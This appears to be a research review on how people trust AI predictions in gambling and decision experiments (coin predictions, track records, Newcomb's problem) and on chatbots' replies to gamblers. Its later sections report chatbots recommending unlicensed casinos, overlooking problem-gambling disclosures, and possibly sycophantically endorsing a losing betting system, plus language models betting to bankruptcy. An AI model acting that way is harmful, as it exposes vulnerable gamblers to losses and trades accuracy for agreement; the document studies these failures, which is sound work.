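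A follow-up study, *Hot hand and gambler's fallacy in teams* (Stöckl, Huber and colleagues, 2015), compared individuals with groups who could discuss their decisions. Groups relied less on the useless experts but also chose the risk-free option less often.

Powdthavee and colleagues cite two other cases of people paying to follow those who had been lucky. Chinese lottery players paid a commission to copy the number choices of previous winners (Yuan and colleagues, 2014), and people in a laboratory paid to bet on players who had guessed coin flips well (Bou and colleagues, 2016).

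### Did the predictions make people bet more?

Unlike Huber and colleagues' participants, the students with the envelopes could choose how much to bet. Powdthavee and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiment, students who had paid or donated for a prediction bet 27% more than the others in round 3, 28% more in round 4 and 40% more in round 5. These percentages are differences in the logarithm of the bet, so they slightly understate the gaps. In round 5, for example, the difference of 0.40 means that buyers bet about 50% more. In the earlier experiment, buyers also bet more in rounds 3 and 5, but not in round 2.

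Powdthavee and Riyanto take the larger bets as evidence that buyers trusted the predictions, which may well be true. But students chose whether to buy a prediction, so the comparison does not show that buying or reading one made them bet more.

A student who planned a large bet had more reason to buy a prediction. On a bet of 10 tokens, even a prediction that was certain to be right would gain the student only 10 tokens on average, which is what it cost. On a bet of 100, a prediction would be worth buying if it had more than a 55% chance of being right. Planning a large bet could therefore have led students to buy predictions, rather than the purchase leading them to bet more.

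Students who enjoyed taking risks may have been more willing to buy a prediction. Suppose 20 students always bet 60 tokens and buy predictions, while 80 always bet 40 and don't buy. The buyers bet 50% more, although the predictions did not change anyone's bet. Powdthavee and his co-authors adjusted for several differences between students, including the previous bet in the first experiment and a measure of risk aversion in the second. They could not adjust for how much a student planned to bet in the current round.

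A better comparison would use the random records. Researchers could compare the average round 5 bet of all students who saw four correct predictions with that of all students who saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, whether or not they bought a prediction. Chance decided which record each student saw, so the two groups should be similar in their planned bets and taste for risk. Any difference too large to be a coincidence would be an effect of the record.

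Neither paper reports this comparison. Their analyses of bet size account for runs of heads and tails, but not for runs of correct predictions. The data from both experiments are public, so other researchers could make it.

They might not find a clear answer, because most students with a perfect record did not buy. Suppose that buying a prediction raises a bet by 40%, and that a perfect record makes 25 more students in every 100 buy one. The average bet of everyone with a perfect record would then rise by only about 10%. In the 2024 experiment, 44 students across all four groups saw four correct predictions, and the amounts students won and lost varied widely. Earnings from the bets averaged 6 Singapore dollars, but one student made 43.60. An effect of 10% would be very hard to detect among so few people.

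Dividing the 10% by the 25 percentage points would recover the 40% effect of buying only if the record affects bets in no other way, which may not be true. A perfect record could make students bolder even if they don't buy, just as their own lucky guesses can. Students who bought earlier predictions and followed them would also have won more tokens, and so would have more to bet.

In a simpler experiment, researchers would show randomly chosen students the prediction for free before they bet. They could then compare these students' bets with those of students whose envelopes stayed closed, without having to account for who was willing to pay.

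## The same record credited to an AI, a person or dice

The students with the envelopes did not know who or what had made the predictions, but a roulette player who asks a chatbot for colours knows that an AI made them, and may react differently to a run of correct calls for that reason. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested how much the source matters. They showed people identical track records and told different groups that the records came from an AI, a person or dice.

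### Twenty-four records, three sources

Herold and colleagues recruited 900 people online and, as planned, excluded the fastest and slowest 5%, which left 810. Each person saw 24 records in random order. Each record was a row of eight successes and failures, and people decided whether to "count on" the next outcome being a success. One of each person's decisions, picked at random, earned them 75 pence if it was right.

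The AI group read that the records showed how well AI models had predicted stock prices, and the human group read the same about participants in an earlier study. In the dice group, each outcome was a die roll that counted as a success if it exceeded a hidden threshold. The threshold stayed the same within a record but could change between records.

Herold and colleagues used real prediction records. They had given ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and human volunteers the ups and downs of an unnamed stock over five trading days and asked whether it would rise or fall on the sixth. They simulated the dice rolls on a computer.

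Every record had an inverted partner, with successes and failures swapped, and a reversed partner, with the outcomes in the opposite order. In this example, S is a success and F a failure:

| Version | Record | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | S S S S F S F S | 6 |
| Inverted | F F F F S F S F | 2 |
| Reversed | S F S F S S S S | 6 |

If people answer differently for the original and inverted records, they are reacting to the number of successes. If they answer differently for the original and reversed records, they are reacting to when the successes came.

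Twelve of the records had five or six successes, and their inverted partners had two or three. Herold and colleagues measured a person's reaction to success as the share of mostly successful records after which the person expected another success, minus the same share for the mostly unsuccessful records. Someone who expected success after ten of the 12 mostly successful records and three of the 12 mostly unsuccessful ones would score 10/12 − 3/12 = 0.58. A score of 1 means the person always expected the more common outcome, and 0 means the number of successes made no difference.

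### Reactions to a good record

| | AI | Human | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a mostly successful record | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Reaction to recent success | about 0 | about 0 | −0.14 |

People reacted to an AI's record almost as strongly as to a person's, and nearly twice as strongly as to the dice's. In the AI and human groups, the probability that people counted on success next time rose from a little over 20% after a mostly unsuccessful record to about 80% after a mostly successful one. In the dice group, it rose from about 40% to 65%.

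The gap between AI and human is small, and the evidence for it is mixed. Herold and colleagues found no statistically significant gap when they compared people's scores, but they did find one in a regression that used every individual answer. The regression allowed for some people being more optimistic than others, but assumed that everyone in a group reacted equally strongly to a good record.

Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, show that this kind of assumption makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. In 30 examples from survey data, dropping the assumption shrank the test statistic by 42% on average. A reduction of that size would lower the test statistic for the gap between AI and human from 3.3 to 1.9, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96. This is only a rough guide, because the examples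 compared people in different countries. The test statistic for the gap between AI and dice is 17, so it would stay well above the cut-off.

The simpler comparison could also have missed a small difference. According to the registered plan, *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions* (2025), its chance of detecting a difference fell below 80% if a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other less than 56.6% of the time.

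The AI label did not make people more optimistic overall. Exactly half of the outcomes they saw were successes, and all three groups expected a success after about 12 of the 24 records. If roulette players react the same way, they will trust a chatbot more after a good run and less after a bad one.

The timing of the successes made little difference in the AI and human groups. Four successes at the end of a record did not make people more hopeful than four at the start, and the regression suggests that late successes made people slightly less hopeful about the AI. This is weaker than a hot-hand belief, which would make a recent streak especially impressive. The students who bought coin predictions after a perfect record may also have reacted to the number of correct predictions rather than to an unbroken run. That experiment cannot separate the two, because a longer perfect record always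 contains more correct predictions.

### Choosing the next forecaster

After the 24 records, people learned how many of their own answers had been right. They then chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last record, with a 40 pence bonus for a correct answer.

Herold and colleagues could influence the feedback without lying because most patterns had turned up several times in their data, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure. They chose real ninth outcomes that made the most popular answers right for half the participants and wrong for the other half. In the AI group, people with the favourable outcomes averaged 16.5 correct answers, and the others averaged 8.

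| Records seen earlier | Chose AI after bad feedback | Chose AI after good feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 65% |
| Human | 88% | 75% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% |

Good feedback made people more likely to stay with the source they knew, by 18 percentage points in the AI group and 13 in the human group. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

About 82% of the dice group, who had seen no forecasts from either source, chose the AI. So did 82% of the human group, but only 57% of the AI group. Seeing the AI fail half the time may have put some people off, as in earlier research on algorithm aversion. They may also have wanted a change, but the human group had just as much reason to want one and was no keener on the AI than the dice group.

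Participants who chose the AI may not have expected it to forecast well. Their bonus depended on correctly judging whether the next forecast would succeed, so a reliably wrong source would have been as useful as a reliably right one.

### What eight rolls reveal about the threshold

Dice have no memory, but that does not justify the weak reaction to them, because the hidden threshold made past successes informative. With a threshold of one, any roll from two to six succeeds, while with a threshold of five only a six does. Many past successes therefore suggest a low threshold, which makes another success more likely.

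Suppose all six thresholds are equally likely at the start. If the chance of success on each roll is *p*, the probability of a particular record with six successes and two failures is *p*⁶(1 − *p*)². Comparing this figure across the thresholds shows how likely each one is after such a record.

| Threshold | Chance of success per roll | Probability of this threshold after six successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
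| 1 | 83% | 39% |
| 2 | 67% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 33% | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the results gives about a 70% chance that the next roll succeeds. The same calculation gives 60% after five successes, 40% after three and 30% after two.

An ideal reasoner in the dice group would therefore always expect a success after a mostly successful record and never after a mostly unsuccessful one, which would be a reaction of 1. The group's actual reaction was 0.30. If the ninth roll were left to chance, the ideal reasoner would be right about 66% of the time, and someone with a reaction of 0.30 would be right about 55% of the time.

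The order of the rolls, by contrast, carries no information about the threshold, so the ideal reaction to recent success is zero. The dice group's reaction was −0.14. People were less likely to count on a success if the successes had come late in the record, which is the gambler's fallacy. They also paid too little attention to the number of successes.

Everyone in the dice group had passed a quiz that asked whether the threshold stayed the same within a record, so they had read the rule. They may have found it harder to work out what the rule implied. In an unplanned analysis by Herold and colleagues, people who did better on reasoning and probability questions reacted to the dice records much as others reacted to the AI and human records.

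A strong reaction to the stock forecasts can be reasonable too. People who think forecasters differ even slightly in lasting skill should count on those who have mostly been right, while people who think the results are pure luck have no reason to prefer either answer. So a reaction of 0.56 does not show that people overrate AI. The yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how sure they were, since people who put the chance of success at 51% and at 95% give the same answer.

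Five ups and downs give a forecaster very little information, and Powdthavee and colleagues note that success in picking stocks probably depends more on chance than on skill. But many people believe that stock prices are predictable. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which many participants believed this even after the experimenters told them that the prices followed a random walk, in which past changes don't help predict the next one.

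### Do people see AI as "quasi-human"?

Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", attributing more intention to its results than to a die's but less than to a person's. This fits an older theory about streaks. In *The hot hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy*, Ayton and Fischer propose that people learn to expect streaks by watching human performance, which does go through good and bad spells, and to expect reversals by watching natural events.

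The experiment is a weak test of this idea because the groups differed in more than the source. The AI and the humans predicted stock prices, while the dice predicted nothing. People may have reacted similarly to the AI and the humans because predicting stock prices seems to need skill. They could believe the AI had that skill without seeing it as at all human, just as they expect an accurate thermometer to stay accurate. Herold and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they thought the AI had intentions.

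The claim that AI ranks below humans is also weakly supported. It rests on the small gap in the regression, and other experiments have found people relying more on algorithms. In *Algorithm Credulity*, Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues (2024) report that people were more likely to follow the same faulty advice when it came from an algorithm than from a human, which reduced their expected earnings by 13%.

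Hanaki and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for stock forecasts from an algorithm, financial experts or students. People offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the least accurate. In a second experiment, participants kept overpaying despite detailed feedback on how much the advice had cost and earned them. These results do not contradict Herold and colleagues' data, because following or paying for advice is different from reacting to a track record. But they make it hard to argue that people generally see AI as an inferior version of a human forecaster.

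A better test of the theory would add a group who saw stock predictions made by rolling a die. If this group reacted to that record as weakly as people did to the dice rolls, the source would matter. If they reacted as strongly as people did to the AI's record, the stock market would be the more likely explanation.

### Fair coins and free stakes

The experiment's larger limitation for gambling is that participants did not choose how much to stake. Every correct answer was worth the same amount, so people who felt surer could not risk more.

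An experiment on advice in games of pure chance could have an AI, a person and a die each predict flips of a fair coin, so that every source has the same task. Powdthavee and colleagues' coin experiments already use fair coins and let players choose their stakes, but do not credit any predictions to an AI.

With a fair coin, a good record should not increase participants' confidence at all, so the correct reaction is 0, not 1 as it was with the hidden threshold. Some participants might suspect a trick with the coin, but this would affect all three groups. If participants trusted the AI's predictions more than the die's, the difference would be due to the source.

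The experimenters would not need to invent any records. Each pattern of correct and incorrect calls across eight predictions has a 1 in 256 chance of occurring, so 2,000 sets of eight predictions from each source would have about a 99% chance of including all 24 patterns that Herold and colleagues used.

Participants would see the next prediction for free, say how likely they thought it was to be right, and then bet as much of their money as they liked. Asking for both a probability and a stake would show whether any extra confidence in the AI's predictions led to larger bets.

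Such an experiment might have to be large, because people differ widely in how much they like to bet. If the standard deviation of the stakes were 60% of the average, the experiment would need about 560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two sources. That is roughly 1,700 people for all three sources, nearly twice as many as Herold and colleagues recruited. About 60 people per group would be enough to detect a 30% difference.

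## Belief that an AI can foresee one's own choices

In two other studies, people believed an AI could predict their own behaviour before it had shown any ability to do so, so they had no track record by which to judge it. Predicting a person's behaviour is closer to fortune-telling than to forecasting share prices.

### Invented predictions about investing

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues gave 238 people predictions about their future as investors. The participants first entered the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test based on the Myers-Briggs types, and played an investment game. In the game they divided a virtual $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. Lee and colleagues told them that astrology, the personality test and an AI would each produce a personal prediction. The predictions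 were in fact stock texts, unaffected by anything the participants did.

Half the participants, chosen at random, received three flattering predictions, which described a rational investor who would earn above-average returns. The other half received three unflattering ones, which described an impulsive investor who would earn below-average returns. In the published examples, only the opening changed with the source. The AI version began with a line about how AI "sifts through the noise to forecast your next move", while the astrology version mentioned the Moon and Saturn.

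Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The prediction is accurate." *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis based on the same 238 people, gives the average ratings across all three sources.

| What people rated | Flattering predictions | Unflattering predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (convincing and accurate) | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalization (describes me well) | 5.18 | 3.70 |
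| Reliability of the source | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that people generally found the predictions convincing holds only for the flattering ones. The unflattering ones scored below the scale's midpoint of 4 on every measure. Based on a statistical model, the thesis also reports that flattering predictions seemed 36% more valid, 42% more personal, 27% more reliable and 22% more useful than unflattering ones. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given 48% instead of 36%.

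Flattery had a similar effect whether the prediction supposedly came from AI, astrology or the personality test. Lee connects this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a vague, general description as applying specially to them. The psychologist Forer demonstrated the effect in 1949, and later research found that people accept such descriptions more readily when they are favourable.

People rated the AI's predictions 0.66 points more valid than astrology's, but no more valid than the personality test's. Since each person rated nearly the same text under all three labels, the gap is fairly good evidence that an AI label is more convincing than an astrological one. Flattery made almost twice as much difference in the same analysis (1.19 points).

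### Trust in AI and trust in horoscopes

People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Each extra point participants gave astrology was associated with an extra 0.31 points for AI, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for participants' ratings of the personality prediction and for traits such as age and attitude to AI. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of "rational superstition", in which people trust a technology for intuitive reasons rather than because they have examined what it can do.

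The similar texts could explain much of this link. Someone who invests cautiously would find "you are more likely to make rational investment decisions" accurate under any label. Each person also got either three flattering predictions or three unflattering ones, which would push the three ratings up or down together. Lee and colleagues don't list whether the predictions were flattering among the factors they adjusted for in that analysis.

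A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs, including whether horoscopes and psychics can predict the future, provides better evidence. Scores ranged from 15 to 95, and each extra point went with a rise of 0.02 in the perceived validity of the AI's prediction, so two people 20 points apart, a typical difference, would rate it about 0.4 points apart. The correlation is modest, and people answered the questionnaire after reading the predictions, which may have influenced their answers. More analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical of the AI, just as students who did well on a probability test were no less impressed by lucky coin predictions.

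Believing the AI was understandable, because ten rounds of investing reveal something about a person's taste for risk, and a real system could have used that information. But the participants had no evidence that this one did. Agreeing with a prediction also had no consequences for them, so the ratings can't show whether they would have acted on it. Lee ends the thesis by proposing an experiment on whether such predictions change how people invest.

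### Newcomb's problem

In the second study, believing in an AI's foresight did leave participants worse off. The study adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes as follows. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. They may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor has already examined the person and guessed which they will do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected them to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

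There is a simple argument for taking both boxes. The money is already in place, so whatever the opaque box contains, taking both brings in $1,000 more. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually find $1 million, while people who take both usually find only the $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice a person makes, the average payoffs are:

one box: *p* × $1,000,000

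both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

One box comes out ahead once *p* exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 as a conflict between two standard principles of choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. One principle, dominance, favours an option that is better whatever the circumstances, while the other favours the option with the highest expected payoff. Two schools grew out of this conflict. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice can bring about, and it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice reveals, and it recommends taking one box, because doing so is a sign that the predictor foresaw it.

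### A sure dollar and an AI's prediction

In March 2026, a research team reported four experiments based on this puzzle, with 1,305 participants in total. In the version with real money, Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing, depending on the prediction.

| Participant's choice | Predictor expected "only Box B" | Predictor expected "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
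| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In the first experiment, 200 people faced either a random picker wheel or an "AI predictor", shown as a robot whose eyes followed the participant's mouse cursor. People moved the cursor over the robot, or clicked on it, until a progress bar was full, as if the robot were studying them. The researchers had programmed the AI to predict "only Box B" for everyone, so with the AI the box always held $3. People who gave up the sure dollar found the $3 and could easily conclude that the AI had predicted their choice correctly. Those who kept the dollar also got the $3 and left with $4.

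The second experiment had 601 participants. Some of those told that an AI would predict their choice first talked with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in luck and how they would feel about losing a gamble. The researchers had told it to end by describing the person's character and saying that it now knew what they would do next. The conversation had no detectable effect on how likely people were to give up the dollar, compared with only reading that an AI would predict their choice.

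Across these two experiments, over 40% of the people facing the AI treated it as an authority on their own behaviour and took only Box B, giving up the dollar. The odds of doing so were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so 3.39 is not the ratio between the shares of people who gave up the dollar. If 43% did so with the AI, then about 18% did with the random device.

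The researchers calculate that this behaviour reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, compared with a group in which everybody takes both boxes. Both percentages describe the same average loss of about 43 cents per person, since 42.9% of people gave up $1. That loss is 10.7% of the $4 each person could have had if Box B was full, and 42.9% of the $1 each could have had if it was empty. About 18% of people facing a random device also gave up the dollar, so people facing the AI lost about 25 cents more each, on average.

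### After the prediction fails

In another of the experiments, 201 people played five rounds against the AI and saw the result each time. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for half of them and "both boxes" for the other half. In the second group, anyone who gave up the dollar found an empty box and had clear proof that the AI had been wrong.

Many of them learned from this, but slowly. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that a typical participant in this group had about a 59% chance of taking only Box B in the first round and a 30% chance in the fifth. In the other group, where Box B was always full, the chance stayed just under 50%. Even 30% is well above the roughly 18% found with a random device in the earlier experiments, although this experiment had no random device for direct comparison.

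Repetition also gave people another reason to take only Box B. A player might give up a dollar in the first round so that the AI would predict the same choice in the second, when a full box would be worth $3. Neal excludes this motive from a genuine Newcomb problem by requiring that people not care how anyone will predict their later choices. Some of the persistence may therefore have come from strategy rather than from a belief that the AI could foresee their choices.

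The researchers also described everyday situations to 303 people. In one, a company has used an AI to predict whether a job candidate will interview elsewhere, and makes an offer only if the candidate is expected not to. The company's decision is final, but the candidate doesn't know the result and must decide whether to accept another interview. The researchers report that the effect of AI predictions appeared in different kinds of decision, though these choices were hypothetical.

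### Was it a mistake to give up the dollar?

Someone who believes the AI is accurate has a respectable argument for taking only Box B. If *p* is the accuracy they believe it has, the experiment's payoffs average 3*p* dollars for taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars for taking both boxes, so taking only Box B does better when *p* is above two-thirds. At a believed accuracy of 80%, the averages are $2.40 and $1.60. This reasoning is valid by the standards of evidential decision theory.

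Neal rejects that standard for any predictor that could exist today. Such a predictor would rely on how similar people tend to behave, and the participant's decision can't change what is already in the box. Neal makes an exception for an almost perfect predictor, which would have to simulate the person's thoughts. Someone making the choice could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice would determine what went into the box. The exception does not apply to a robot that follows a mouse cursor, because it cannot simulate a person's thoughts.

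The finding holds whether or not the participants' reasoning was sound. They were randomly assigned to face either the AI or a random device, so the difference between the groups shows that describing the predictor as an AI led people to give up money. If their reasoning was sound, it still relied on an unsupported belief that the AI would be right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI had given them no evidence of such accuracy, and in the first experiment it made the same prediction for everyone.

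It is less clear whether the AI changed how people reasoned. The researchers fitted a model in which some people treat their own choice as a clue to what is in the box. The estimated share of such people was 68% with the AI and 44% with a random device, but both estimates were so uncertain that there was only an 83% probability that the share was higher with the AI. People in both groups may have reasoned in much the same way and simply expected the AI to be more accurate.

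The first two experiments also can't show that AI has a special authority, because they compared it only with random devices. A psychologist introduced as an expert on human behaviour might have persuaded just as many people to leave the dollar behind. Neal also cites 1992 research by Shafir and Tversky, done long before anyone could chat with a language model, in which 65% of people took one box. Shafir and Tversky suggested that uncertainty can lead people to take one box, because they don't think through what they would do if they knew its contents. But people facing the random device were equally uncertain, so uncertainty can't explain the whole difference.

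### Predictable people and unpredictable wheels

Machines can predict human choices better than chance, even when people try to be random. Stanton's *The Aaronson Oracle* describes machines that engineers at Bell Laboratories built in the 1950s to play matching pennies. In this game, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A machine built by the mathematician Claude Shannon looked for patterns in its opponent's play and played as if they would recur. By its final tally, it had won 5,010 plays against people and lost 3,507, a win rate of 59%.

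The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a program that predicts whether a person will press F or D next. It is right about 70% of the time, largely because people switch between the keys too often, a pattern consistent with the gambler's fallacy. One student typed so unpredictably that the program was right only half the time.

On the evidential view, an AI as accurate as Aaronson's program would just about justify leaving the dollar behind, since taking one box would average $2.10 and taking both would average $1.90. At the 59% accuracy of Shannon's machine, taking both would be better by 46 cents on average. But Shannon's machine and Aaronson's program learned from a player's earlier choices in the same game, whereas the AI in the first experiment had only a moving cursor.

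A chatbot that has seen a player's last hundred roulette bets might predict which colour the player will pick next, but those bets would not help it predict where the ball will stop on a fair wheel. Someone can therefore consistently believe that an AI can foresee their choices but not the roll of dice. In the box experiments, people were less than half as likely to give up the dollar when the predictor was a random device as when it was an AI.

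About 18% nevertheless gave up a dollar when facing the random device. Neither decision theory supports this, because a random result is unrelated to the person's choice and taking both boxes is worth $1 more on average. Some of these people may have misunderstood the game, although everyone had to pass a comprehension check. Others may have felt that the device would reward restraint.

Superstitious people may be the most likely to extend their trust in AI from human choices to games of chance. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI's predictions higher. The more superstitious participants in Monson and colleagues' study were more likely to assign identical boxes unequal chances of holding a prize. But neither Lee and colleagues nor the Newcomb researchers asked anyone to trust an AI's prediction of a die roll or a wheel spin.

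## What chatbots say to people who gamble

In a 2025 survey by the polling company YouGov, 16% of British bettors had used AI in the past year to guide a gambling decision, such as which bookmaker to use or which team to back. The share was 33% among bettors aged 18 to 34 and 4% among those over 55.

Much of this use probably concerns sport, where information can improve a bet. About a quarter of the bettors said they were likely to use AI for sports bets in the following year. AI may appeal to them because many bettors enjoy doing research. In Siena Research Institute's *American Sports Fanship Survey* (2026), 85% of American sports bettors said they bet partly because they enjoy researching players and teams.

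When YouGov asked bettors what else they would consider using AI for, 35% chose learning how to play a game and 31% chose tips or predictions. A roulette player could save money by learning that a single-zero wheel has a smaller house edge than a double-zero one, but not by asking AI to predict the next colour.

YouGov's figures leave out people who only play the lottery, so they can't show how many people ask a chatbot for lottery numbers. This group may be large. Gallup (2026) found that 31% of US adults had bought a state lottery ticket in the past year, a higher share than for any other kind of gambling it asked about.

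### Replies to people with a gambling problem

Some people tell a chatbot that their gambling worries them. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* tested how two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, reply to such messages. The researchers wrote nine messages based on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire about behaviour such as chasing losses and borrowing money to gamble. Twenty-three treatment professionals wrote their own answer to each message, then picked the better of the two models' replies without knowing which model had produced it.

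Llama received more votes on seven of the nine messages. This is weak evidence that it was better, because if the 23 professionals had picked at random, one model or the other would have led on at least seven messages about 18% of the time. The professionals saw strengths in the replies but complained that some were too long, were easy to misunderstand, or encouraged the person to keep gambling. Such encouragement can increase a gambler's expected loss even if the reply contains no mistake about the odds.

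Gamblers may also mention a problem in the middle of a conversation about bets. In September 2025, a journalist from the technology site CNET asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for sports betting advice, then about problem gambling, then for betting advice again. According to Tulane's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025), both chatbots recommended bets without mentioning the question about problem gambling. Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane University, suggested that they had probably given the first request for betting advice more weight than that question. If so, a chatbot could overlook a single sentence about a gambling problem in a long discussion of betting. One journalist's test can't show how often this happens.

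### Where to bet

Safeguards are also uneven when people ask where to gamble. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports that when the journalism group Investigate Europe asked seven chatbots in ten countries for things such as casinos without age checks, three-quarters of the replies recommended sites with no European licence. All seven named casinos outside Gamstop, the British scheme that lets people block their own access to online gambling. Overall, though, Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos.

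Later tests in 2026 found similar problems. According to *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (2026), an article on the gambling site Gambling.com, all ten AI assistants in a study by KVA named casinos without a Dutch licence, and three implied that the casinos were legal or approved by the regulator. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, found that all the leading chatbots gave direct links to election-betting markets, although betting on an election is a crime in Texas.

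These tests concern the law and consumer protection. They show whether a chatbot will recommend an illegal casino, but not whether it describes the odds of roulette correctly.

### A user who insists that a system works

A chatbot that gets the odds right at first may still give way when a player disagrees. This would be an example of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 usually affirmed people's plans for how much of a prize to give away. Those plans were a matter of preference, unlike the factual question of whether a betting system beats roulette.

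The player may honestly cite an impressive record. Suppose someone bets €10 on red, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops after one win or six losses in a row. On a single-zero wheel, the chance of six losses in a row is (19/37)⁶, or 1.8%. The player therefore wins €10 in about 98 attempts out of 100 and loses €630 in the other two. The average loss is about €1.74 per attempt, which is the usual 2.7% of the average total stake of €64.

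About 69% of people who tried this system 20 times would win every time. Each of them could truthfully tell a chatbot that the system had never failed. A sycophantic chatbot might then agree that the system works, even though a losing system usually produces such a record.

Researchers could test for this with a simulated user who describes the system, disputes the chatbot's first answer and then reports 20 wins out of 20. They would check whether the chatbot still gave the same average loss at the end. Some simulated users should be right to dispute the answer, for example when the chatbot has confused single-zero and double-zero wheels. Otherwise, a chatbot that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

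### Language models at a losing slot machine

Language models can also make gambling decisions. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a simulated slot machine. (This is a different team from the one that gave people invented predictions about investing.) An expanded version for the 2026 NeurIPS conference covers six small or low-cost models from 2024 and 2025.

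Each game started with $100, and in each round the model could bet or stop. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake, so the house edge was 10% and stopping immediately was the best choice on average. The stake was always $10 with fixed betting, while with variable betting the model chose a stake between $5 and $100.

Lee and colleagues also added up to five elements to the prompt: an instruction to the model to set itself a target, an instruction to maximize its reward, a suggestion that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 1,600 games with fixed betting and 1,600 with variable betting.

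| Model | Bankrupt, fixed betting | Bankrupt, variable betting | Average loss, fixed | Average loss, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $9.96 | $59.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $4.25 | $16.99 |

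Every model lost more with variable betting, mainly because it staked more in total. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, staked an average of $570 per game with variable betting and $90 without it, and lost roughly a tenth of what it staked in both cases.

A model that goes bankrupt more often doesn't necessarily lose more money on average. A model that bets all $100 in the first round has a 70% chance of going bankrupt but loses only $10 on average. Gemini went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude but lost about half as much, because it played about four rounds per game while Claude played about 28.

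Part of the difference in bankruptcies also follows from the rules. A model that bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models played an average of between two and nine rounds with fixed betting.

For a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues had three of the models play with the same maximum stake whether they had to bet the maximum each time or could bet any amount up to it. With a $70 maximum, Gemini went bankrupt in 62% of games when it could choose its stake and in 20% when it could not, although it bet less per round when it could choose. Averaged over the three models, letting them choose increased bankruptcies at all four maximums tested. But the prompt in these games contained all five additional elements. With the plain prompt, the two OpenAI models never went bankrupt, whether or not they could choose.

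### Betting again after a loss

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B separated the freedoms that variable betting offers. The model could stop in every condition, but its control over the stake varied.

| Control over the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Choose once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Choose every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
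| Choose every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The large increase came when the model could choose again after each result. It then always bet again after a first loss, compared with 18% of the time when the stake was fixed at $70. Its stakes were less than half as large, but it played so many more rounds that the total staked rose from about $68 to $490 per game. At a house edge of 10%, the expected loss rose from about $7 to $49.

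The models also took more risks when they had a target. In another game, the six models chose between a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. Asking the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. They also raised their target during the game between 25% and 37% of the time, so it was not a reliable stopping point. A person who asks a chatbot to help turn $100 into $200 gives it a similar goal, though the chatbot is then advising rather than playing.

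In slot-machine games with variable betting, many models kept gambling even when the prompt gave both the payout and the chance of winning, which were all the numbers they needed to work out that they should stop. These prompts did lead to 5 to 8 percentage points fewer bankruptcies than other prompts with the same number of elements.

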